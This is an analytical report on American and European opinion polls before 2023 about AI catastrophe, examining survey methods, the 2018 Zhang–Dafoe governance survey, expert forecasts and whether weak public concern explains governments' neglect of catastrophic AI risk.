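# Public Concern about AI Catastrophe in Opinion Polls before 2023, and Whether It Explains Government Neglect

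## What the polls measured and what they are used to explain

Before 2023, pollsters in the United States and Europe repeatedly found that many people said, when asked, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worried them, but few ranked it among the most important problems. Over the same years, governments wrote a good deal about AI but adopted almost no policy to address the chance that it might cause a catastrophe. A common explanation is that officials neglected the danger because voters gave them no reason to address it. Whether this is right depends partly on what governments did in those years and partly on what the polls measured, which is less obvious than the headline percentages suggest.

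### Catastrophe, concern and salience

An AI catastrophe is harm from AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The usual account starts with general AI, a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. Such a system might design a better one, and so on, until the machines were far more capable than the people who built them and out of their control. Most arguments about AI concern harms outside this definition, such as biased hiring programs, lost jobs and faked videos. Someone can worry about all of those without having thought about extinction, and a pollster who asks only "does AI worry you?" cannot tell that person from one who fears extinction.

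Respondents also differ in what they understand "AI" to mean. In *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang, a political scientist who had worked on the 2018 American survey on AI governance, cites a 2018 British survey in which a quarter of respondents mentioned robots when they described AI. Zhang adds that the public tends to see AI as futuristic and to overlook the AI software it already uses.

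Concern is the worry a person reports when a survey asks about a subject. Salience is how high that subject ranks among the things the person thinks about and votes on without prompting. Scam phone calls, for example, cause high concern but have almost no salience. Many people will sincerely say that scam calls worry them if asked, but hardly any will choose a member of Congress based on the issue.

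Most polling on AI measures what people believe and offers only weak evidence about how they vote. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of roughly 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. It distinguishes between what people think about something, how they feel about it and what they do about it, and warns that none of these translates directly into the others. The vast majority of the public opinion questions in the database were about what people thought, meaning what they knew or believed. Voting is something people do, so answers to these questions may not show how people would vote.

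### How a poll works

To estimate the views of some 250 million American adults, a pollster questions a sample of one or two thousand. Ideally, chance alone would decide who is in the sample, but some kinds of people answer more readily than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. Suppose people with a university degree make up 35 percent of adults but 50 percent of the sample. The pollster then counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 ÷ 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 ÷ 50). If 40 percent of the graduates and 60 percent of the others say they are worried, the raw result is 50 percent and the weighted result is 53 percent.

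The margin of error describes how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 samples in 100 will fall within that distance of the true figure. For a result of 50 percent among 1,000 people, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many people, and weighting widens it a little (to about 3.2 points in this example). Many pollsters recruit from online panels of volunteers, which are not random samples, so they use the formula largely by convention and the 95-in-100 rule is not guaranteed to hold.

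The margin of error also covers only random sampling error. Dreksler and colleagues stress that survey results on AI depend heavily on how the question is framed and when the survey takes place. Even a perfect sample cannot correct for a badly worded question.

The question format matters most for distinguishing concern from salience. A closed question has fixed answers, such as very worried, somewhat worried, not very worried and not at all worried. It suits the measurement of concern, but the pollster chooses the subject, and even respondents who had never thought about AI before have to pick an answer. Some will agree with whatever statement the pollster puts to them, a tendency called acquiescence. With an open-ended question, respondents answer in their own words, and coders then sort the answers into categories. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open-ended question known as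 the most important problem question, in which they ask what the most important problem facing the country is and offer no list.

That question has its own weakness in that it measures small percentages imprecisely. Among 1,000 respondents, 1 percent is ten people, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way. Pollsters can use the question to establish that a subject ranks very low, but they cannot use just two such surveys to show that its share has risen from half a percent to 1 percent.

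### What governments wrote about AI before 2023

The Obama White House addressed AI catastrophe directly in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (12 October 2016). A subcommittee drawn from about twenty federal departments and agencies, including the CIA, wrote the report after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 replies. The report described a scenario in which machines build better machines, and a dystopian version in which humans end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst." It concluded that worries about so distant a prospect "should have little impact on current policy."

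The Council gave two reasons. First, it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. Second, it held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near-to-medium term whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on longer-term capabilities. The claim about timing was less certain than it sounds. Some pages later, the Council's report cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which was 24 years away. The claim about policy matters more here, because an official who believed it had no reason to change course, however much the public worried.

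Still, the Council wrote that it was prudent to pay some attention to the possibility of harmful superintelligence. It recommended that officials track milestones in AI at home and abroad, and that industry warn the government when one was near. It also thought that public concern might grow if competition made the commercial laboratories more secretive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had submitted its own comments and was unlikely to be complacent about those dangers. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), it called the result "very promising."

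But the administration focused on AI's economic effects. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had told a workshop that summer that his biggest worry about AI was that there was too little of it. The follow-up promised in October, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out in December and dealt with automation, jobs and growth.

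The long-term question disappeared under the next president. On 11 February 2019 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which the Federal Register published as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order set five principles for federal agencies: achieving technical breakthroughs, developing standards and lowering barriers to testing, training workers, building public trust while protecting civil liberties and privacy, and protecting America's advantage over its rivals. It mentions safety in connection with testing AI systems and sharing federal data, but it does not mention superintelligence, loss of control or catastrophe.

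The European Union opted for binding rules on companies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the draft AI Act of 21 April, sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. The Commission proposed to ban, among other things, AI that manipulates people subliminally in ways likely to harm them, and it also promised to strengthen Europe's ability to compete. The primary objective, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum*, was a properly functioning internal market, in which a company would face one set of AI rules instead of a different set in each member state. The proposal also aimed to protect safety and fundamental rights. Its list of stand-alone high-risk systems covered those whose risks had already appeared or were likely to appear "in the near future." That test left little room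 for a danger that most officials placed decades away, although the Commission kept the power to add new uses within the areas already covered.

British ministers came closest to naming AI catastrophe as a job for government. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published in September, is mostly a plan for growth, and the title of its foreword describes a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower." Ministers put their "first focus" on the economic and social effects of existing systems. But they also wrote that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence," meaning a system whose aims depart from human ones. Two of the ten actions in the governance chapter followed from this. The Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, and officials would work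 with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The timetable put the work on catastrophic risks in the slowest of three groups, for the next twelve months and beyond.

So governments gave most of their attention to competitiveness and ethics (privacy, fairness, rights), and addressed catastrophe only in a few paragraphs and some promises to monitor the risk. Official neglect here means the near absence of policy aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

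The public appears in these documents mainly as people who might refuse the technology. Trump wanted trust and confidence so that Americans could get the full benefit of AI. The European Commission wanted people to have the confidence to embrace it, and the UK Government expected to reach its aims best with broad public trust. The public opinion that concerned officials here was reluctance to use AI, which they meant to ease. The Commission had also held an open consultation before drafting, which drew 1,215 contributions, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. Those individuals were not a random sample, so the consultation could show officials what the people who wrote in wanted, but not what voters at large would put first.

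### The explanation as a chain

Set out step by step, the claim that weak public pressure explains the neglect runs like this:

1. People worried little about AI catastrophe, or only vaguely.
2. They therefore ranked it low among public problems.
3. Officials therefore expected to win or lose no votes over it.
4. Officials therefore did nothing about it.

If the claim about worry is true, surveys that ask about catastrophe itself, rather than AI in general, should find either little concern or concern that shifts a lot with small changes in wording. Steady, widespread worry about catastrophe would refute the claim. The rest of the explanation could still hold, because people can worry a great deal about something, such as scam calls, and still rank it below the price of groceries. The explanation therefore depends much more on low salience than on low concern.

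The low ranking should appear both in open-ended answers, where the pollster has not mentioned AI, and when people choose among several dangers. If it appeared only in open-ended answers, the wording might partly explain it, since a question about the most important problem facing the country invites people to name current problems.

For low public concern to explain government neglect, officials must also know roughly how voters rank the subject and be motivated by the hope of winning votes or the fear of losing them, an incentive called electoral pressure. That is a reasonable guess about a president but a weaker one about the European Commission, whose members are not elected to their posts, so pressure would have to reach them through national governments and the European Parliament. Officials must also have expected voters to remain inactive on the subject. Views that voters do not act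 on now, but that officials expect could be aroused later, are called latent opinion, and people do sometimes begin to act on their views about technology. Zhang notes that voters used referendums to ban nuclear power in Austria in 1978 and in Italy in 2011. In 2020 hundreds of British students protested against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials threw the grades out even though no election was near. A government that expected a similar public reaction to AI might have had reason to act early, even with the subject at the bottom of every ranking.

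It is hardest to show that a lack of votes caused the lack of policy, because other things could have caused the same inaction. The National Science and Technology Council gave two possible reasons in 2016: general AI was believed to be decades away, and the right policy was believed to be the same in any case. Fear of falling behind other countries may be a third. Officials seldom write down that they are ignoring a problem because nobody will vote on it, so the absence of such an admission is very weak evidence that votes didn't matter. The reasons they did write down are somewhat better evidence of their motives. The British and American governments did undertake to monitor the danger, so the claim to test is that officials did very little and would have done much more if voters had cared. If governments began to act on catastrophic risk after 2022 while voters still ranked it low, the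 lack of votes cannot have been enough by itself to prevent action.

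## The 2018 American survey on AI governance

Much of the best evidence from before 2023 on how much Americans worried about AI comes from a single survey. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported the results of a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. Zhang was a doctoral student at Yale, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They asked respondents about AI as one danger among many, about thirteen policy problems that AI might create, and about future machines able to do almost any job. Respondents appear to have little worry about AI in the first set of answers, a lot in the second, and divided views in the third. Zhang and Dafoe called their findings "more suggestive than conclusive."

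### How the survey worked

The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A* describes how YouGov used sample matching to make its panel of volunteers resemble the country. YouGov first drew a random set of people from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large government survey, to represent the adult population. It then interviewed 2,387 members of its panel and kept 2,000 who matched that set on gender, age, race and education. Finally, it weighted the 2,000, also accounting for region and 2016 presidential vote.

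Matching works if panel members think like other people of the same age, gender, race and education. That may not hold in a survey about technology, because people who volunteer to answer questions online are probably more comfortable with computers than people who don't. Among these respondents, 58 percent of those with computer science or programming experience supported the development of AI, compared with 31 percent of those without. So if the sample is biased, it probably understates public worry about AI.

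Zhang and Dafoe preregistered nearly all of their analysis, according to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), their shorter conference paper on the same survey. Preregistering means filing a plan before analysing the data, which stops researchers from trying dozens of comparisons and reporting only those that happen to look striking. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures paid for the work.

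Some respondents were not paying attention. Zhang and Dafoe gave about a quarter of the sample a list of ten technologies and asked which of them used robotics. Only 68 percent ticked "industrial robots used in manufacturing." People who spent an unusually short or long time on the survey were more likely to miss such items. Small percentages in this survey, including the ones about extinction, are therefore somewhat suspect.

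### AI among fifteen global risks

At the start of the survey, before reading anything about AI, each respondent rated five dangers chosen at random from a list of fifteen. Most of the fifteen were familiar, such as terrorist attacks, food crises and global recession. The survey defined a global risk as an uncertain event or condition that could have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of the world's population. The AI item referred to intended or unintended consequences of AI that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment." That description includes harms much less severe than AI catastrophe, such as mass unemployment.

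Respondents placed the chance of each risk happening within ten years in one of seven bands, and rated the damage it would do from minimal (0) to catastrophic (4). AI ranked near the bottom on both measures. Its mean likelihood was 45 percent, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, while natural disasters had the highest at 69 percent. Its mean impact was 2.29. Only failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25, and the use of weapons of mass destruction scored highest, at 3.04.

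Readers can recalculate the likelihood figures from the raw results in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* by counting each band as a single value close to its middle. The table compares AI with cyber attacks.

| Chance within ten years | Counts as | Harmful consequences of AI | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 11.26% | 2.04% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% | 16.43% | 4.28% |
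| 20–40% | 30% | 15.95% | 7.74% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 19.36% | 15.78% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 11.56% | 22.66% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 8.30% | 16.44% |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 7.71% | 22.40% |
| Don't know or skipped | left out | 9.43% | 8.65% |

The mean is the sum of each share multiplied by its value, divided by the total share of people who gave an answer. For AI this is (11.26 × 2.5 + 16.43 × 12.5 + … + 7.71 × 97.5) ÷ 90.57, or about 44 percent. The same calculation gives about 69 percent for cyber attacks. The published figures are 45 and 68 because Zhang and Dafoe kept the people who did not know and gave them an average value. Giving them 56 percent, the mean across all fifteen risks, reproduces both figures. With 573 people rating AI, the margin of error on its mean is roughly three points, so chance cannot explain the 25-point gap between AI and cyber attacks.

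Respondents were split on how much damage AI would do. About 15 percent of those who rated AI thought the damage would be catastrophic, the same share as for a global recession or for conflict between major countries. AI's mean impact score was lower because 22 percent called the damage minimal or minor, compared with 9 percent for a recession and 6 percent for conflict.

The survey does not show that Americans in 2018 gave AI nearly even odds of doing global harm by 2028. The fifteen mean likelihoods add up to about 8.4, so the average respondent apparently expected eight of these disasters within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may think the world is in a worse state than it is, or may have set a low bar for "significant negative impact," although they find the second explanation hard to square with the high scores for damage. They also suggest that people chose answers near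 the middle of the scale, and for this reason they warn against reading the likelihoods literally.

The scale gives good reason for the warning. A respondent who picked bands at random would average 50 percent, so inattentive answers pull the average for every risk towards the middle. The scale also cannot record very small probabilities, so a respondent who put the chance at one in ten thousand would count as 2.5 percent. Comparisons between risks are much more reliable than the levels, and AI ranks low in them.

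The World Economic Forum, whose 2018 report supplied the survey's list of risks, had also surveyed nearly 1,000 experts, who were no more alarmed than the public. According to a footnote in *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report, those experts rated "adverse consequences of technological advances" as less likely and less damaging than other risks. The comparison is rough because that category combined AI with geo-engineering and synthetic biology. Still, the footnote seems inconsistent with the chapter's main text, which cites the same Forum report as evidence that experts took AI more seriously than the public did.

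### Thirteen problems for companies and governments

Later in the survey, each respondent considered five of thirteen "AI governance challenges," one at a time, and read a few sentences on what might go wrong with each. Respondents then said how likely the problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years, in the United States and around the world, and how important it was for "tech companies and governments" to manage it carefully.

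| Challenge | Very important | Mean likelihood, US | Mean likelihood, world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 63.7% | 67% | 69% |
| Cyber attacks | 62.1% | 66% | 69% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 58.7% | 62% | 61% |
| Surveillance | 58.5% | 69% | 71% |
| Autonomous weapons | 58.3% | 55% | 62% |
| Digital manipulation | 57.7% | 69% | 71% |
| Hiring bias | 56.9% | 60% | 62% |
| Value alignment | 56.5% | 60% | 64% |
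| Criminal justice bias | 56.1% | 56% | 58% |
| US–China arms race | 55.9% | 60% | 63% |
| Disease diagnosis | 55.6% | 60% | 63% |
| Technological unemployment | 54.1% | 62% | 65% |
| Critical AI systems failure | 52.6% | 55% | 58% |

"Critical AI systems failure" was the item closest to AI catastrophe. It ranked last, even though its description mentioned a worry that failures or accidents involving AI in the military, power grids and hospital networks could cause "10 percent or more of all humans to die," which in 2018 meant more than 750 million people.

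The range of responses is too narrow to show that Americans cared more about their data than about the death of a tenth of humanity. The top and bottom of the list are eleven points apart, and the margin of error on each share is about 3.5 points. Critical failure does rank below data privacy, but it is statistically level with technological unemployment and disease diagnosis. On the survey's importance scale of 0 to 3, the means range from 2.47 to 2.62. Only 11 percent of respondents called critical failure "not too important" or "not at all important." Another 15 percent did not know, the highest share for any item, and excluding them raises the share answering "very important" to 62 percent.

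About 85 percent of respondents aged 73 and over called each of these problems very important, compared with 40 percent of those under 38. This 45-point gap between age groups was much larger than the 11-point gap between issues, which suggests that the question measured how readily people call things important at least as much as which things they cared about. The format encouraged this because respondents didn't have to choose one problem over another.

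Zhang and Dafoe found it striking that respondents rated critical failure as less important than "value alignment," whose description mentioned only AI systems that might go against their users' values, "such as physically harming people." They proposed that respondents had weighted importance by probability and so gave an unlikely disaster a lower rating. The survey's figures fit this explanation poorly. Respondents gave critical failure a 58 percent chance of affecting large numbers of people worldwide and value alignment a 64 percent chance, a difference probably too small to offset 750 million deaths. It seems more likely that many people pictured something milder, such as a blackout, or overlooked the death toll.

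The answers on likelihood also conflict with those from the start of the survey. Respondents had given "harmful consequences of AI" a 45 percent chance, but they later gave a failure that might kill a tenth of humanity 55 percent for the United States and 58 percent for the world, though the more extreme event should be less likely. The wording may explain part of this, because the later question was whether the "challenge" would affect many people, and a lesser failure could do that. But by then respondents had also read a definition of AI and a concrete account of how things might go wrong. If a few sentences of description can make a danger seem more likely, people probably had no settled view of it.

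News coverage may have influenced the order. The authors point out that the four problems respondents thought most likely (surveillance, digital manipulation, data privacy and cyber attacks) were all prominent in the media at the time. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress two months earlier about the leak of user data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

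Calling a problem important also did not mean asking the federal government to solve it. The question on importance named companies and governments together, so a respondent who wanted Google to handle everything would have given the same answer as one who wanted a new federal agency. Some 82 percent of respondents agreed that AI or robots need careful management, but only about a quarter had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the federal government to manage AI in the public's interest. About four in ten had that much confidence in technology companies.

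### Machines that can do almost any job

Only the last part of the survey included questions about the kind of system that most arguments about AI catastrophe concern. *High-level machine intelligence*, the final chapter of the Center for the Governance of AI's report, covers these questions. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that high-level machine intelligence exists when machines can perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. They told respondents to ignore jobs that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury.

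Respondents expected such machines soon. The median forecast was a 54 percent chance by 2028, 70 percent by 2038 and 88 percent by 2068. The 2028 median matches none of the values of the seven answer bands because the authors assigned the mean forecast, 54 percent, to the 13 percent of people who said they did not know, and the median fell among them. Among people who gave an answer, the median choice was the band from 40 to 60 percent, "equally likely as unlikely."

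The next questions were about support for developing such machines and their long-run effect on humanity if they could be built.

| Long-run impact on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
| On balance good | 21% |
| More or less neutral | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |
| Don't know | 18% |

Thirty-four percent expected harm and 27 percent expected good. Development was supported by 31 percent and opposed by 27 percent, while 29 percent were neutral. Support for AI in general had been stronger, with 41 percent in favour and 22 percent against, after respondents read a list of everyday uses such as translation and spam filters. People were more wary of more capable machines, but supporters of developing them still outnumbered opponents. At least 7 percent of adults expected harm but did not oppose development, since 34 percent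 expected harm and only 27 percent were opposed.

The 12 percent who chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction" are the survey's most direct evidence of fear of AI catastrophe. Sampling error is about 1.4 points either way. Careless answers could add more error. If one respondent in ten had picked among the six options at random, they would account for nearly 2 of the 12 points. But random answers would inflate "extremely good" just as much, and more than twice as many people chose the worst outcome as the best. The option's wording is less precise, since someone who feared a permanent dictatorship, or just very high unemployment, could reasonably have chosen it too.

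Women were much less likely than men to support developing high-level machine intelligence (25 percent compared with 39 percent). The survey report contrasts this with a claim, common at the time, that mainly men worry about advanced AI. The survey found no statistically significant difference in support between Democrats and Republicans, so neither party's supporters stood out as opponents of the technology.

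### How AI researchers had answered

Zhang and Dafoe had already helped to ask AI researchers similar questions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 researchers in May and June 2016, and 352 responded.

The researchers expected high-level machine intelligence much later than the public did. The Center for the Governance of AI combined individual forecasts by the same method in both surveys, and the combined forecast reached a 50% chance by 2026 for the American public and by 2061 for the researchers. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. The researchers' definition required machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the public's required them only to do *almost all* tasks better than the median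 human.

Zhang and Dafoe gave two reasons for doubting that definitions mattered much, neither of them strong. The first was that the gap was too big for a change of definition to explain. But when Grace and colleagues asked some of their researchers a logically similar question, about the automation of all occupations, the date for even odds moved from 45 years away to 122. The second reason was a 2017 pilot survey of the public, which they say used the researchers' definition and produced similar forecasts. However, the wording they quote from it describes a system with the intelligence of "an average human being," which is looser still.

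An older survey provides better support. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on four groups of experts questioned in 2012 and 2013. Their definition was much closer to the public's, describing a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most lines of work. The median expert saw an even chance of such a machine by a date between 2040 and 2050, still more than a decade after the American public's date. So the public probably did expect such machines sooner than experts did, but by less than 35 years.

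On average, the public and the researchers were both close to neutral on whether the machines would do good or harm. Scoring the five outcomes from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good) gives a mean of −0.17 for the public and 0.08 for the researchers.

The figures for extinction are harder to compare, because the surveys measured different things. Members of the public each chose one outcome, while the researchers assigned probabilities to all five, on average giving 9 percent to "extremely bad" (the median was 5 percent) and 27 percent to "extremely good." An American who held the average researcher's view would have had no reason to choose the extinction option, since other outcomes were more likely. The 12 percent who chose it were therefore people who thought disaster the most likely outcome. Any number of the other 88 percent might have put the chance of disaster at 5 or 10 percent,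 but the survey could not record that.

Researchers' answers also vary from survey to survey, so there is no single expert opinion to compare with the public's. Müller and Bostrom found that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, found a median probability of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) reported that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But people can think a catastrophe improbable and still want work done to prevent it. In 2016, the median researcher put the chance of the worst outcome at 5 percent, yet 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12 percent wanted less.

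### Why AI ranked low among the global risks

Zhang and Dafoe suggested two possible explanations for AI's low rating among the fifteen risks. The average American may not have regarded AI as a substantial global risk, or Americans may have been seriously concerned about advanced AI in the long run but not expected harm within ten years, the period the question covered. If the first explanation is right, officials had little concern to respond to, whereas the second would mean that the public was concerned, but about events beyond the next few elections.

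For the second reading, they cited the 34 percent who expected long-run harm and added a short calculation. It assumes that AI can do global harm only if high-level machine intelligence arrives. The chance of harm if such machines exist is then the overall chance of harm divided by the chance that the machines arrive. With the likelihoods above, 44 ÷ 54 is about 81 percent, close to the report's "implied" risk of 80 percent. Taken at face value, this would mean that Americans thought high-level machine intelligence very likely to bring global harm.

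That conclusion depends almost entirely on the opening assumption. The AI item covered any widespread harm to people, the economy or the environment, and the AI of 2018 or something slightly better could plausibly cause that through cyber attacks or lost jobs. Let *q* be the percentage chance of global harm if high-level machine intelligence does not arrive by 2028, which the survey data do not determine. The implied risk if it does arrive is then (44 − 0.46*q*) ÷ 0.54. This is 81 percent if *q* is zero, 56 percent if *q* is 30, and 44 percent if people thought harm equally likely either way.

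Both inputs are also the sort of likelihoods that the authors warn against taking literally, and dividing one by the other does not remove the pull towards the middle of the scale. They are averages over different numbers of people, 573 and 2,000, and the ratio of two averages need not describe anybody's beliefs. A respondent who gave harm from AI a likelihood of 70 percent and high-level machine intelligence 50 percent would have an implied risk of 140 percent. On a more direct question in the survey, 34 percent expected such machines to be bad for humanity. That share should have been far higher if people really thought the machines 80 percent likely to bring global harm.

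The data favour a weakened version of the first reading. The second requires people to expect the machines soon and the harm much later. The authors suggest that respondents may have held this coherent view, but did not ask them about it. The question on long-run impact had no time limit, so widespread dread of the distant future should have appeared there, but the average answer was only slightly worse than neutral. The ten-year limit alone also can't explain AI's low score, since critical AI systems failure had the same limit and scored at least ten points higher.

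The phrase "no substantial risk" makes the first reading too strong. About 63 percent of those who rated AI as a global risk thought the damage would be at least moderate. They saw AI as a danger, but a lesser one than cyber attacks or extreme weather. Their conflicting answers suggest that few had thought about it much.

The second reading may still be right about some of the 12 percent who chose the extinction option. Zhang and Dafoe put their raw data online, so anyone could check whether those people gave AI a low chance of doing harm within ten years. Only about 67 of them would have rated AI among their five global risks, so the answer would be rough.

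## Other American polls from 2015 to 2022, and why their answers differ

In the 2018 survey, 12 percent of Americans chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction." Other polls from these years, with questions that would sound similar in a headline, found that 32, 44, 50, 57 and 67 percent of people were alarmed about AI. Most of this spread comes from how the pollsters asked rather than from changing opinion, since the surveys that found 12 and 32 percent were taken only about a month apart.

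### Polls on whether AI threatens humanity

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015 and asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race." Forty-four percent were worried (16 percent very and 28 percent somewhat), while 55 percent were not too worried or not at all worried. Worry fell with education, from 54 percent among people with no more than a high school education to 28 percent among college graduates. When Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question, the worried share had risen to 55 percent.

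Monmouth also reused a question that the polling firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 39 percent then and 42 percent in 2015. Much American pessimism about AI therefore predates almost all of the technology now called AI.

In April 2017 the polling firm Morning Consult released a survey in which it asked 2,200 Americans whether they agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat. According to Matt Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge*, 50 percent agreed and 31 percent disagreed. Scherer, who writes about AI and the law, was more interested in the 71 percent who supported national regulation of AI. Only 37 percent supported it strongly, which he thought was "not enough to make this a campaign issue anytime soon."

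The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found much less alarm when it surveyed 1,535 adult internet users between 9 and 11 May 2018. Asked whether AI represented a threat to human beings, 32 percent said it did, 24 percent said it did not, and 44 percent did not know or gave no answer. In April 2019 the pollster Scott Rasmussen reported that 57 percent of voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race and 43 percent did not, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019), a post on a conservative blog.

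The highest figure comes from *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a poll of 2,200 adults that Morning Consult conducted for the Stevens Institute of Technology between 8 and 10 September 2021. About half of them rated each of 18 "potential negative consequences of greater AI adoption in everyday life." Sixty-seven percent found "artificial intelligence becoming uncontrollable" very or somewhat concerning, which put it eighth on the list. Loss of privacy came first with 74 percent, and only racial bias and gender bias concerned fewer than half. Yet 48 percent of adults thought the positives of wider AI use outweighed the negatives, and 29 percent thought the opposite. At least 15 percent of adults (67 + 48 − 100) must therefore have found uncontrollable AI concerning and still thought the positives outweighed the negatives.

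| Poll | What respondents judged | Alarmed | Not alarmed | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, 2015 | Worry that AI could threaten the human race's existence | 44% | 55% | 1% |
| Morning Consult, 2017 | AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Brookings, 2018 | AI is a threat to human beings | 32% | 24% | 44% |
| Rasmussen, 2019 | AI is at least somewhat of a threat to the human race | 57% | 43% | none reported |
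| Morning Consult for Stevens, 2021 | AI becoming uncontrollable | 67% | 18% | 15% |

### Why the answers differ

Some of these questions are much easier to say yes to than others. Monmouth's 44 percent includes everyone who was even somewhat worried that AI could eventually pose a threat, and a person could have that worry while thinking extinction very unlikely. The 2018 governance survey made respondents pick the most likely outcome from a list, so the two results are compatible. The shares giving the strongest answers are also fairly close, with 16 percent of Monmouth's respondents very worried about the threat to human existence and 12 percent of Brookings's very worried about AI in general. The Stevens poll is an exception, since more than a third of respondents called uncontrollable AI very concerning, but its question did not mention the human race.

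How a poll treats people without an opinion matters at least as much. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only if someone volunteered it, and 1 percent did. Brookings listed it as an answer, and 44 percent chose it or skipped the question. Among the rest, 57 percent saw a threat (32 ÷ 56) and 43 percent did not, the same split that Rasmussen reported a year later. The match is partly luck, because the questions and samples differed. But the handling of "don't know" can evidently raise the reported share from a third to a majority even if opinions stay the same. For explaining what governments did, 32 percent is probably the better figure, since people who won't say whether AI is a threat are unlikely to vote on the issue.

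Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, probably inflated Morning Consult's 50 percent in 2017. To agree sincerely that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, a respondent had to rank it above nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Yet Scherer reported that only 38 percent of the same sample called AI unsafe, so at least 12 percent agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe. Respondents also split 39 percent to 39 percent on whether the country should rely on AI more or less.

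People may also have understood "existential threat" to mean only a serious problem. Pollsters can check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement. If 50 percent of one half agree that AI is the greatest threat and 45 percent of the other half agree that it is not, the agreement means little. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how many of the 50 percent believed the statement.

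Support for regulating AI varied with the format too. Brookings, which offered "don't know," found 42 percent in favour and 17 percent against. In 2022, MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* gave 2,050 adults a series of statements to agree or disagree with, including one that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection." Eighty-two percent agreed with it, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts. Support may have grown in the four years between the polls, but the MITRE statement also gave people a reason to agree and none to disagree.

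Respondents were also judging different technologies. Monmouth told people that AI meant computers carrying out thought processes similar to those of humans, sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves." Before the question about human existence, Monmouth's respondents had considered armed drones that choose which buildings to attack and machines that make safety decisions at nuclear power plants. Brookings gave no definition, and its "threat to human beings" could cover a driverless car that runs over a pedestrian. In the Stevens poll, "uncontrollable" might mean an AI catastrophe, such as a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, or just a social media feed that its owner can't manage.

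### Answers from people who had not thought about it

Many respondents had little to base an answer on. In Monmouth's poll, 30 percent had never heard the term "artificial intelligence," and 35 percent had read or heard nothing about recent developments. Of this second group, 98 percent still answered the question about the human race, and 47 percent were worried, compared with 44 percent of those who had heard a lot. Knowing something about AI apparently made almost no difference to whether people feared it, although education did affect it.

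*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Calice, Bao and colleagues, 2020), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured this lack of familiarity more thoroughly, using a YouGov survey of 2,700 adults from February and March 2020. Fewer than 15 percent felt mostly or very informed about the science of AI, its uses, its effects or its regulation. Forty-two percent did not know whether President Trump had signed an order to increase AI research, which he had done a year earlier. Between 24 and 42 percent chose the neutral "neither/nor" answer to each of six statements about AI, and they chose it most often for the statement that AI is morally acceptable.

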